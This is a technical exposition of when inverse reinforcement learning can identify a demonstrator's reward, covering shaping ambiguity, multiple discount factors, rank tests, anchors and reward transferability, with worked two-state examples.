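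We check the second reward by computing the values it implies. In L, exp(−1.609) + exp(−0.223) = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, whose logarithm is 0. In R, exp(3.777) + exp(2.391) = 43.68 + 10.92 = 54.60, whose logarithm is 4. These are the values we chose. The probability of staying in R is 43.68/54.60 = 0.8, and the probability of moving from L is exp(−0.223) = 0.8, as observed.

The two rewards imply very different motives. Under the first, heading for R gives a higher immediate reward, and the future is irrelevant. Under the second, heading for R gives a lower immediate reward in both states, and the demonstrator does it only because being in R is so valuable later.

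Adding a constant to v only adds a constant to the reward, so the remaining freedom here is a single number, d = v(R) − v(L). In both states, the immediate reward for heading for R exceeds that for heading for L by 1.386 − 0.5d. The log-policy and the reward for getting to R both have d = 0. The reward for being in R has d = 2.773, which makes the immediate rewards of the two actions equal. If d is any larger, heading for L has the higher immediate reward.

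### When λ is unknown

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows λ. If we double λ and v together, every term in the formula for r doubles, and the policy stays the same. A demonstrator with λ = 1 who gets 1.386 for reaching R is therefore indistinguishable from one with λ = 10 who gets 13.86, because the second demonstrator's larger reward offsets their greater tendency to choose at random.

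The behaviour determines only the ratio r/λ, so an unknown λ adds one free number to the n values v(s). Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units. This is harmless when studying one demonstrator whose randomness stays constant, but not when comparing two people. If one heads for R 80% of the time and the other 60%, the first may want R more or may choose less randomly.

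A very small λ causes a practical problem even when the observer knows its value. Inferior actions become so rare that their log-probabilities are hard to estimate.

### Maximum-entropy methods and myopia

Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms descend from the maximum-entropy method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. It starts from whole trajectories rather than single choices, and assumes that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward:

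P(s₀, a₀, s₁, …) = (1/Z) ρ(s₀) Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) exp(r(s_t,a_t)),

where ρ is the distribution of starting states and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Cao and colleagues compare this with the trajectories of a noisily rational demonstrator. The two match if π(a|s) is proportional to exp(r(s,a)), which amounts to λ = 1 and a value function that is the same in every state. They conclude that many methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic, meaning that it weighs only the immediate reward.

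They qualify this in an appendix. The trajectory formula agrees with a noisily rational demonstrator who does look ahead, but only as long as actions have deterministic outcomes. Over a finite horizon without discounting, and with λ = 1, the log-probability of each action is r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V depends on the time left. When these log-probabilities are summed along the trajectory, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus the value of the starting state.

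For example, suppose an agent chooses once between two options. Option A leads to a prize worth 1, and option B leads to a fair coin toss for a prize worth 3 or nothing. The choice itself gives no reward, and there is no discounting.

| Model (λ = 1) | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| Myopic demonstrator | 0.50 |
| Noisily rational demonstrator | 0.62 |
| Trajectory formula | 0.80 |

The trajectory formula gives A a weight of exp(1) = 2.72 and B a weight of ½ exp(3) + ½ exp(0) = 10.54. It also gives a 95% chance of winning the prize after choosing B, although the coin is fair. When the formula is used to predict behaviour from the true reward, "optimistic" describes it better than "myopic", because its predictions assume that the demonstrator can influence the coin.

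The myopia appears when one fits the formula to data. In a long record of real choices, the coin lands on each side about equally often, and the formula can fit that only if winning the prize worth 3 has the same reward as winning nothing. Cao and colleagues derive the general result for a variant with time-dependent rewards. The best-fitting reward is Q − V, the log of the policy, up to a constant at each time step. It matches the demonstrator's reward only if the value function does not vary across states.

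Kang agrees that the argument holds for stochastic transitions and applies it to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017. This method trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learned policy, and trains the policy to make them indistinguishable. The classifier contains a score f and puts the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator at exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the learned policy. If training succeeds completely, the learned policy equals the demonstrator's and the classifier outputs a probability of one half for every transition. Then exp(f) = π(a|s), so the score is again the log-policy. Kang points out that this score contains no more information than Hotz–Miller inversion extracts from the frequencies, and that turning it into a reward takes a separate argument.

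The criticism does not apply to every method called maximum entropy. Ziebart's later work (2010) maximises "causal" entropy, which conditions each choice only on what the demonstrator has already seen. The resulting choice probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/λ), and van der Laan and colleagues use "maximum entropy" in this sense. These methods account correctly for random future outcomes, but they still identify the reward only up to shaping.

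### How much depends on the form of the noise

Inferring the sizes of the value differences between actions, and not only their signs, depends on an assumption about how the demonstrator errs. Ranking the actions requires only a weak form of that assumption. If each action's value is perturbed by an independent private shock from the same distribution, the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, whatever the shape of the distribution. Choice frequencies therefore rank all the actions in a state, including those an exact optimiser would never take.

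The sizes depend on the shape. The formula exp(Q/λ) follows from Gumbel shocks, and normally distributed shocks with the same variance would translate the same frequencies into different gaps in value:

| Probability of the better of two actions | Gap in Q, Gumbel shocks | Gap in Q, normal shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 5.61 |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 8.62 |

The two agree to within about 10% for choices the demonstrator makes fairly often, but diverge widely for very rare ones. Observers often care most about the rare choices. For example, they may want to know how bad a driver thinks it would be to hit a pedestrian. Rare choices are also the hardest to measure. A hundred visits to L give an estimate of the gap of 1.386 with a standard error of about 0.25, but if the demonstrator never takes an action in those visits, counting gives that action a probability of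 zero and a reward of minus infinity. Van der Laan and colleagues avoid this by assuming a positive lower bound on every action's probability.

Changing the shape of the noise does not change the number of free values as long as the observer knows the shape, but letting the amount of noise vary between states does. If the demonstrator has λ = 1 in L but is tired or distracted in R and has λ = 3 there, the same 80% implies a gap of 1.386 in L and 4.159 in R. With a separate unknown λ for each state, the frequencies would still rank the actions within a state, but would no longer show whether the choice in L matters more to the demonstrator than the choice in R. The observer cannot determine the λ values from the policy, because for any positive values some reward reproduces the policy exactly.

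## Extra data and assumptions that single out one reward

The policy of one noisily rational demonstrator determines the reward up to a constant and n − 1 other numbers. In the two-state example, the only other number is the difference d = v(R) − v(L). An observer can try to determine these numbers from behaviour that the same reward produces under other conditions, or by making assumptions about the reward.

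### A second discount factor

In the two-state example, every reward that fits the observed policy has two properties. Heading for R pays 1.386 − 0.5d more than heading for L, and a step that begins in R pays d more than a step that begins in L and ends in the same place. Since the demonstrator can reach the same two places from either state, being in R is worth exactly d more than being in L, whatever the discount factor. With this reward and a discount factor γ′, the demonstrator therefore satisfies

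log( probability of heading for R / probability of heading for L ) = 1.386 + (γ′ − 0.5)d.

The unknown d drops out only at γ′ = 0.5, which is why the first policy contains no information about it. Suppose we also observe the demonstrator at γ′ = 0.25. If the reward is for getting to R (d = 0), the demonstrator still heads there 80% of the time, because the reward comes at once. If the reward is for being in R (d = 2.773), it comes one step later, and the less patient demonstrator heads there only 67% of the time. Observing 67% gives d = (log 2 − log 4)/(0.25 − 0.5) = 2.773.

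### Value-distinguishing environments

Cao and colleagues state the general condition for two environments with the same states and actions but possibly different transition probabilities, T₁ and T₂, and discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. They call the pair *value-distinguishing* if the equations

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′), for all s and a,

hold only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. The left-hand side is a change to the reward that has no effect on behaviour in the first environment, and the right-hand side is one that has no effect in the second. In a value-distinguishing pair, only adding a constant has no effect in either.

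One theorem shows that if two noisily rational demonstrators have the same reward and a known λ, and their environments are value-distinguishing, then their policies determine the reward up to a constant.

To prove it, suppose that r and r′ both fit both policies. Two rewards that fit the same policy differ by w(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) w(s′), where w is the difference between their value functions. In the first environment, this means r − r′ equals the left-hand side above for some w₁, and in the second, it equals the right-hand side for some w₂. The two sides are therefore equal for all s and a, so w₁ or w₂ is a constant c, and r − r′ is (1 − γ₁)c or (1 − γ₂)c everywhere.

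We can check the condition in the two-state example when only the discount factor changes. Comparing two steps that start in the same state and end in different ones gives γ₁[w₁(R) − w₁(L)] = γ₂[w₂(R) − w₂(L)]. Comparing two steps that start in different states and end in the same one gives w₁(R) − w₁(L) = w₂(R) − w₂(L). If γ₁ and γ₂ differ, both equations can hold only when the differences are zero, so any two different discount factors suffice. They also suffice in the linear-quadratic model with Gaussian noise, but not in every environment. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for only 2n unknowns, so the condition holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

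Two policies can also be incompatible. In the example, the formula for the second discount factor gives the same probability of heading for R from both states. If the second demonstrator headed for R 70% of the time from L and 55% from R, no single reward could explain both policies.

Cao and colleagues repeated their ten-state experiment after adding a second policy, computed from the same reward but with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95. The search now consistently recovered the reward up to a constant. The remaining error, which they attribute to the optimisation algorithm, was about a tenth as large as with one policy.

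The observer needs to know both discount factors. Someone who took the second one to be 0.4 instead of 0.25 would compute d = 6.93 from the same data. The assumption of a common reward is easier to defend for one person in two situations than for two people. It can fail even for one person if the transition probabilities change, because the theorem requires r(s,a) to stay the same. Suppose the demonstrator gets a reward of 1.386 on arriving in R, and actions begin to lead to the wrong state 10% of the time. The expected reward for heading for R then falls from 1.386 to 1.247, and the expected reward for heading for L rises from 0 to 0.139.

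### How different the environments must be

In theory any two different discount factors are enough, but in practice they have to be well separated. The estimate of d divides a difference between two measured log-ratios by γ′ − 0.5, so a small denominator magnifies any sampling error. The table assumes the true d is 2.77 and we observe 100 choices at each discount factor.

| Second discount factor | Probability of heading for R | Standard error of d |
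|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.78 | 6.9 |

With a second discount factor of 0.45, reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 480,000 choices at each discount factor.

For larger problems, Cao and colleagues suggest examining the singular values of the linear system that determines the two value functions. These measure how strongly the observed quantities respond to changes in the unknowns in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the free constant. If the second smallest is tiny compared with the largest, the reward is identifiable in principle, but small errors in the estimated policies will cause large errors in the recovered reward.

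### A rank test for several demonstrators

It is hard to tell from the definition whether two given environments are value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent test that a computer can run. Let M_a and N_a be the transition matrices of action a in the two environments, and I the identity matrix. For each action, form the block

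[ I − γ₁M_a   I − γ₂N_a ]

and stack the k blocks on top of each other. The resulting matrix has 2n columns, one for each unknown value of each demonstrator. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. The rank can never reach 2n, again because of the constant.

In the two-state example, the rank is the required 3 when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.25, but only 2 when both are 0.5. A third demonstrator adds n columns and another set of blocks, and the required rank becomes 3n − 1.

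Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35 every time, which meets the condition (2 × 18 − 1). The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares where moves sometimes go astray, whether they changed how often this happens or only the discount factor. These results suggest that two demonstrators are enough in environments without special structure.

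If the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, the rank is misleading, because the slightest error can raise the rank of a matrix that fails the test. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask for a margin. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, measured by the most that their difference can stretch a vector of length 1. The true matrix passes if the second smallest singular value of the estimated one exceeds

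ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂).

With 5 actions, discount factors up to 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this threshold is 0.028. The sample size needed grows as 1/ε², so halving ε requires about four times as many samples.

### Choosing the environments

An exact optimiser's choices show only which option is better, so observing two policies is rarely enough to identify the reward. Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments in which the optimiser acts. They distinguish "representational" ambiguity, such as the units of a reward, from "experimental" ambiguity, which further observation can remove. For state-only rewards, they show how to remove all the experimental ambiguity if the observer can set the transition probabilities freely.

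1. To find the best state, put the candidates in pairs and let the demonstrator either stay where it is or switch to the other member of the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. Repeat the procedure to find the worst state.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there for ever and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α, with no way out of either. If the demonstrator stays, the state's reward is at least α times the lowest reward plus 1 − α times the highest. If it gambles, the reward is at most that.
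3. Adjust α separately for each state, halving the range of possible rewards each time, until the range is narrower than the desired error ε.

If rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the number of experiments needed for n states and an error of ε grows only with log(n/ε). For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 are enough: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to place the others. In the three-state example, where always going to R gave no evidence about M, a demonstrator with r(L) = 0, r(M) = 0.2 and r(R) = 1 would stay in M when α is above 0.8 and gamble when α is below 0.8.

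Experimenters seldom have this much control. When they must choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh recommend a greedy rule, which picks the environment that removes the most volume from the set of rewards that still fit, assuming the least informative response. If the set's initial volume is at most V, the greedy rule needs at most m log(V/ε) experiments to get within ε of what the best strategy guarantees with m experiments.

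Amin and Singh report that choosing a series of mazes to shrink the feasible set is an effective way to identify the reward. They tested this on simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which the observer could place the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze and the wide-margin heuristic, even the best combination of maze and penalty weight misjudged some square's reward by more than 5.

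### Behaviour near a deadline

A demonstrator who faces a deadline can supply the extra data without a change of environment, because the future matters less as the deadline approaches. At the last decision, if nothing has value afterwards, only immediate rewards count. In the two-state example, a demonstrator who gets 1.386 for reaching R heads there 80% of the time at every decision, including the last. One who gets 2.773 for each step that begins in R does the same until the last decision, then chooses each action half the time because neither offers more reward.

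Kuno Kim and colleagues published an identifiability result of this kind in 2021 for deterministic environments in which nothing has value after the deadline. Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions and any known final reward. The reward for each step must not depend on how much time is left.

Suppose there are T decisions. The policy at the last one determines the reward up to the n values v(s) that the states have at that point. Working backwards to the starting state s₀ along any sequence of actions a₀, a₁, … gives

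V₀(s₀) = G(a₀, a₁, …) + Σ_s m(s; a₀, a₁, …) v(s),

where G depends only on known quantities and m is the expected discounted number of visits to s. The left-hand side is the same for every sequence, so comparing different sequences gives linear equations for v. These determine v up to a constant if the visit counts of different sequences form n linearly independent vectors, a condition that Cao and colleagues call *full action rank*. They also require *full access*, meaning that every state can occur at the last decision. In the two-state example, two decisions are enough. Starting from L with γ = 0.5, staying first gives visit counts of 1.5 for L and 0 for R, while moving first gives 1 and 0.5.

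With deterministic transitions, both conditions hold if the demonstrator can stay in the starting state and makes more decisions than the steps needed to reach the farthest state. If it can't stay there but can return by two loops whose lengths share no factor greater than 1, both conditions still hold with a long enough horizon. For example, 7 decisions suffice when the loops take 2 and 3 steps and every state is within one step of the start.

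The result fails if the states alternate between two groups, as in a game where the demonstrator alternates between red and black squares. Adding c to the reward of every red square and subtracting c/γ from the reward of every black square doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour, because it can't change the order in which it visits the two colours.

Using a deadline to identify the reward takes more data than observing a policy that does not change, because each stage has its own policy and the observer has to watch many episodes from start to finish. The observer also has to know what the demonstrator gains at the end. For example, an employee who leaves a job may still care about a reference.

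### What no number of environments can reveal

Some ambiguity remains however many demonstrators we observe. Rolland and colleagues call a variable *exogenous* if it is part of the state but its next value depends only on its current value, not on the actions or the rest of the state. The weather is exogenous for a commuter. They prove that when the state includes such a variable, the reward is not identifiable even up to a constant, although the variable may behave differently in each environment.

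Adding a bonus for sunny days to the commuter's reward raises the value of all her options by the same amount, because she gets the bonus whatever she does. Her choices therefore stay the same in every environment where she can't influence the weather. They may still show that sunshine makes cycling more attractive relative to driving, but not whether she likes sunshine itself.

Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid with 400 states in which wind pushes the expert in randomly changing directions. Observing experts under different wind patterns narrowed down the reward, but experts beyond the fourth did not narrow it further. They conjecture that four were enough because of the number of directions the wind can take.

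They found a larger gap in a standard model of corporate investment. A firm chooses how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level that it can't control. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, which gives 400 states. Two firms whose productivity varied by different amounts gave a matrix of rank 552, but identification requires rank 799. This leaves 247 numbers undetermined besides the constant.

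If the reward in this model is a weighted sum of the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation and its investment, only three weights are unknown. The corresponding matrix then has the highest possible rank, 803, and the two policies determine the reward exactly. This includes the constant, because no weighted sum of these three quantities is the same in every state. The restriction also rules out the productivity bonus that behaviour can't reveal. The result depends on the assumption that the firm cares only about these three quantities.

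### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward is state-only, a common assumption in machine learning, a single noisily rational demonstrator may be enough. Cao and colleagues start from their formula for the rewards that fit a policy. It must give the same number for every action in a state, so, for a reference action a₀ and every other action a,

λ [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ_s′ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)] v(s′) for every s.

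A state-only reward can explain the policy exactly when these equations have a solution v. There are n(k − 1) equations but only n unknowns, so for most policies there is no solution.

In the two-state example, both states give the same equation, 1.386 = 0.5[v(R) − v(L)], so v(R) − v(L) = 2.773, which is the reward for being in R. If the demonstrator headed for R 80% of the time from L but only 60% of the time from R, the equations would give two different values for v(R) − v(L), 2.773 and 0.811, so no state-only reward could explain the behaviour. In that case, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

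Data can therefore refute the state-only assumption, but behaviour can pass the test even when the assumption is false. For example, a demonstrator whose true reward is 1.386 for getting to R also produces the policy in the example. Its behaviour passes the test, so the observer wrongly concludes that it gets 2.773 for being in R. The assumption is doubtful whenever actions themselves are penalised, for instance for the effort or fuel they use.

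When a state-only reward exists, it is unique up to a constant if and only if every non-constant function of the next state has an expected value that depends on the action in at least one state. Cao and colleagues state this as a condition on kernels, requiring that only constant vectors v satisfy (P_a − P_a₀)v = 0 for every action a. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors in a single environment identify an arbitrary reward under the same condition. The condition fails when the state includes an exogenous variable such as the weather, because no action changes its expected value.

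In their work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, Fu and colleagues proposed a condition that is easier to picture. Two states are linked if the demonstrator can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Their theorem requires all states to be linked. Cao and colleagues object that the role of actions in this condition is imprecise, and that the condition is too weak on some readings. For example, if the demonstrator has only one action, all states may be linked, but its behaviour contains no information about the reward.

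The same can happen with two actions. Suppose that, from every state, one action leads to L, M and R with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the other with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. All three states are linked, but the demonstrator reaches M with probability 0.3 whichever action it takes, so its behaviour is consistent with any reward for being there.

Cao and colleagues prove a corrected version for environments where transitions are deterministic, or where each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. In these environments, state-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

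To see why the links are necessary, suppose a commuter can reach a station platform only from the ticket hall, and can go from the hall only to the platform, so nothing else links to the platform. Adding c to the reward for being in the hall and subtracting c/γ from the reward for being on the platform leaves the total discounted reward for the journey unchanged, so we can't tell which of the two places she dislikes.

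Adversarial methods rely on this kind of argument to turn the log-policy they learn into a reward. Kang finds that this step is valid only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is again ambiguous.

### Anchors

Econometricians usually allow the reward to depend on the action but fix the reward of one action, called the anchor, in each state. The anchor can differ between states. It is often the option of doing nothing, but in Rust's 1987 model of bus engine replacement, the anchor is the decision to replace the engine.

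Kang gives a proof that this is enough and credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper. Let a_s be the anchor in state s and g(s) its known reward. Since λ log π(a_s|s) equals Q(s,a_s) − V(s),

V(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a_s|s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a_s) V(s′).

This is the equation for the value of always taking the anchor action when the reward at each step is g(s) − λ log π(a_s|s). Because γ is below 1, it has exactly one solution. Once V is known, the formula for the rewards that fit gives r(s,a) for every other action, with no undetermined constant.

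In the two-state example, suppose staying earns zero reward in both states. Then V(s) = −log π(stay|s) + 0.5V(s), so V(L) = −2 log 0.2 = 3.219 and V(R) = −2 log 0.8 = 0.446. The difference V(R) − V(L) is −2.773, the opposite of what the state-only assumption gave. The inferred reward is 2.773 for moving from L to R and −2.773 for moving back. L is now the more valuable state because the demonstrator can earn a positive reward by moving only from L.

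The equation for V has a solution for any policy that gives every action positive probability, so no behaviour in a single environment can show that an anchor is wrong. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, since it does not restrict which behaviour the model can represent. But anyone who takes the result to be the demonstrator's own reward is assuming that the anchor is true. If the demonstrator gets 1.386 for ending a step in R, the reward for staying there is 1.386 rather than zero, and the inferred reward for moving from R to L is wrong by 2.773. In general, an error in the anchor's reward can cause errors up to (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times as large in the other rewards, which is a factor of 3 at γ = 0.5 and 39 at γ = 0.95.

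A second environment would test whether staying has a reward of zero. If it did, the demonstrator would head for R 89% of the time at a discount factor of 0.25.

### Anchoring an average

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces the single anchor action with a weighted average:

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) for every s,

where the observer specifies the weights μ, which sum to 1 in each state, and the average reward g. A single anchor is the case where one action has all the weight. For any choice of μ and g, exactly one reward fits the policy. With λ = 1 it is

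r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s),

where Q is the action value of the policy μ under the reward log π(a|s) − g(s). The table compares several assumptions in the two-state example. All four rewards explain the observed policy perfectly.

| Assumption | v(R) − v(L) | Stay in L | Move to R | Stay in R | Move to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only, with 0 for L | 2.77 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
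| Moving gives 0 | 0.92 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| The two actions average 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Staying gives 0 | −2.77 | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |

A measured average is more useful than one set to zero by convention. Suppose a second set of records shows the conditions and outcomes of patients treated by the same doctors, but not which treatment each patient received. If the doctors' reward is the expected outcome, the mean outcome for each condition is the average reward under the doctors' policy. Taking μ = π and setting g to these means then identifies the reward of every treatment. The policy leaves exactly one number per state undetermined, and the means supply it. Records of patients' outcomes under standard care can be used the same way, with standard care as μ.

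Unlike an anchor chosen for convenience, outcome records are evidence about the reward itself. But they give the doctors' own reward only if the doctors are pursuing the recorded outcome. If the doctors also weigh cost or discomfort and the records cover only survival, g is wrong, and the error spreads to the other rewards as it does with a wrong anchor.

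## When equivalent rewards give different behaviour in a new environment

An anchor or another normalisation picks one reward out of the feasible set. Every reward in that set predicts the same behaviour in the environment where the demonstrator acted. In a new environment, the choice can matter a great deal, because rewards that were equivalent in the original one may not be equivalent there.

### Degrees of equivalence

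Two rewards r(s,a) can agree in several ways. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with the differences that each one permits.

| The two rewards give the same | They may differ by |
|---|---|
| optimal policies in this environment | shaping, positive rescaling, and any change that leaves the same actions best |
| ranking of all policies in this environment | shaping and positive rescaling |
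| noisily rational policy in this environment, with λ known | shaping |
| noisily rational policy under all transition probabilities | a constant |

The ranking orders policies by expected discounted reward, without any entropy bonus. Each kind of agreement implies those above it but not those below. In the three-state example, changing r(M) from 0.2 to −50 leaves "always go to R" optimal but reverses the ranking of "always go to M" and "always go to L". In the two-state example, doubling the reward for getting to R preserves the ranking of policies but raises how often the demonstrator heads for R from 80% to 94%.

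*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) starts from the earlier result in the last row. That result holds even if the transition probabilities vary only slightly, as long as they can vary in every direction.

Requiring two rewards to give an exact optimiser the same optimal behaviour in every environment is a looser condition. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal behaviour. Neither does doubling the penalty for an action, if the penalty is already too large for any later advantage to offset. This second case doesn't arise when rewards depend only on the state, and Amin and Singh's result then leaves only an added constant and a positive scale undetermined.

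### Testing whether the data suffice for a use

An observer doesn't always need the strongest kind of agreement. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general test of whether a data source is informative enough for a given use.

A *reward object* is anything that can be computed from a reward, such as the optimal policy, the noisily rational policy or the action values. A reward object f groups rewards so that r and r′ are in the same group exactly when f(r) = f(r′). If f describes the data, unlimited data are enough to identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is.

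The intended use, g, also sorts rewards into groups. Someone who wants an optimal policy, for example, can accept any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The data suffice if every group of f lies inside a single group of g:

f(r) = f(r′) implies g(r) = g(r′), for all rewards r and r′.

The test depends only on f and g, so a better algorithm cannot change a failed result. If the data fail the test, anything computed from them fails too. For example, if knowing every action value is not enough for some use, knowing a policy computed from those values is not enough either.

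Skalse and Abate apply the test to three models of the demonstrator: the exact optimiser, the noisily rational demonstrator (which they call a maximiser of causal entropy), and the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The last two both choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), but for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, Q is the action value of an exact optimiser. It makes mistakes, but values each action as if it would make none afterwards. For all three models, they assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the demonstrator fits the model exactly.

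| Demonstrator | Ranking of policies here | Optimal policies here | Optimal policies after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimiser that uses every optimal action | no | yes | no |
| Exact optimiser that may leave some out | no | no | no |
| Boltzmann-rational | yes | yes | no |
| Noisily rational | yes | yes | no |

A "yes" means that the policy always determines the item in that column. If an exact optimiser may ignore some of its optimal actions, the observer can't tell whether an unused action is worse or just as good. The only exception to the "no" entries for the ranking is an environment with one state and two actions. The last column covers changes to either the transition probabilities or the discount factor, but changing the discount factor has no effect if actions never influence the next state.

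For the two noisy models, a reward is therefore safe to use in the environment where the observer inferred it, but not necessarily in a new one.

### When an action stops working

In the two-state example, suppose that "move" breaks, so that both actions leave the demonstrator where it is. In L, the two actions now have the same consequences, and only their immediate rewards can favour one over the other. With λ = 1, the log-odds of choosing "move" equal r(L,move) − r(L,stay). The formula for the rewards that fit the old policy gives

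r(L,move) − r(L,stay) = [log 0.8 + v(L) − 0.5v(R)] − [log 0.2 + v(L) − 0.5v(L)] = 1.386 − 0.5d,

where d = v(R) − v(L), as before. The probability of choosing "move" in L is the logistic function of this number, 1/(1 + exp(0.5d − 1.386)).

| d | Assumption that leads to it | "Move" in L before | "Move" in L after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The two actions average 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.77 | The reward is state-only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
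| 4 | None of those discussed | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| −2.77 | Staying gives 0 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Since d can be any number, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 is given by some reward in the feasible set. In the three-state example, we could still predict the demonstrator's behaviour after it lost the option of going to R, because its remaining options worked as before. Here the demonstrator keeps the option, but the option's effect has changed.

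The wrong choice can also cause a large loss. Suppose the true reward has d = 0 and an engineer gives a machine the reward with d = 4. If the machine optimises exactly, it always stays in L, because the reward it was given is −1.609 for staying and −2.223 for trying to move. Its total under the true reward is then −3.219, while always trying to move would give −0.446. The loss of 2.773 is the largest possible for any policy starting in L.

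### Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

Some of this disagreement comes from attaching rewards to actions. The original reward was 1.386 for any step that ended in R. In the old environment, we can write this as a reward of 1.386 for choosing "move" in L, because that action always led to R. After the breakdown, a demonstrator rewarded for choosing "move" still chooses it 80% of the time, but one rewarded for arriving in R has no reason to prefer either action and chooses each half the time.

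Skalse and Abate therefore let the reward also depend on the next state, as r(s,a,s′). Potential shaping then doesn't affect the predicted behaviour when the transition probabilities change, because the bonus depends on the state the demonstrator actually reaches. In this form, the reward for getting to R and the reward for being in R differ only by shaping, so both predict 50% after the breakdown.

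But a reward of this form has an additional ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate call *S′-redistribution*. It covers every change to r(s,a,s′) that keeps the average reward of each action the same under the old transition probabilities. Rewards for transitions that never happened can change freely. The demonstrator never made a failed attempt to move from L, so its behaviour contains no evidence about the reward for one. The observer could assume that the reward depends only on where a step begins and ends, which would give 50%, but the old data cannot confirm this assumption.

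Redistribution also explains why a small change in the environment can have a large effect. Suppose an action leads to R half the time and to L half the time. Adding 1,000 to the reward for landing in R and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for landing in L leaves the average reward unchanged. If the chance of landing in R rises to 0.51, the same alteration adds 20 to the average.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect through shaping. In the original two-state example with d = −1,000, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.51 reduces the probability of heading for R from 80% to 0.02%.

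### Measuring the distance between rewards

To measure how far a learned reward is from the true one, it's not enough to subtract one from the other. A reward and 1,000 times that reward may be far apart numerically but rank all policies identically, while 0.001r and −0.001r are close together but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison", which they compute in three steps:

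1. Remove shaping and redistribution by replacing each reward with a standard member of its group. One way is to fix any policy π and use Q_π(s,a) − V_π(s). Another is to pick the member with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero, to remove the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards. Halving the ordinary Euclidean distance gives a number between 0 and 1.

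In the original two-state environment, the four rewards in the breakdown table are all at distance 0 from one another. After the breakdown, we compare them using the smallest sum of squares in step 1. Any function of the state is now a shaping bonus, so this step subtracts the average reward of the two actions in each state. This leaves half the gap 1.386 − 0.5d, with opposite signs for the two actions. Step 2 keeps only the sign of the gap, or gives zeros if there is no gap. The reward with d = 0 is therefore at distance 0 from the reward with d = −2.77, 0.5 from the one with d = 2.77 and 1 from the one with d = 4.

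These distances limit the damage from optimising the wrong reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the values of a policy under rewards r₁ and r₂, and suppose r₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. Skalse and Abate prove that switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance(r₁, r₂),

where the constant U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant: for any two rewards, some switch that r₂ approves of loses at least that much. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

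The distance measures losses from optimisation, not errors in predicting a noisy demonstrator. The rewards with d = 0 and d = −2.77 are at distance 0 after the breakdown because they rank all policies the same way, but one predicts that the demonstrator will choose "move" 80% of the time and the other 94%. One must also compute the distance for the environment where the reward will be used. An earlier measure, EPIC (Gleave et al., 2021), ignores transition probabilities. It also bounds the loss, but Skalse and Abate's guarantees are stronger.

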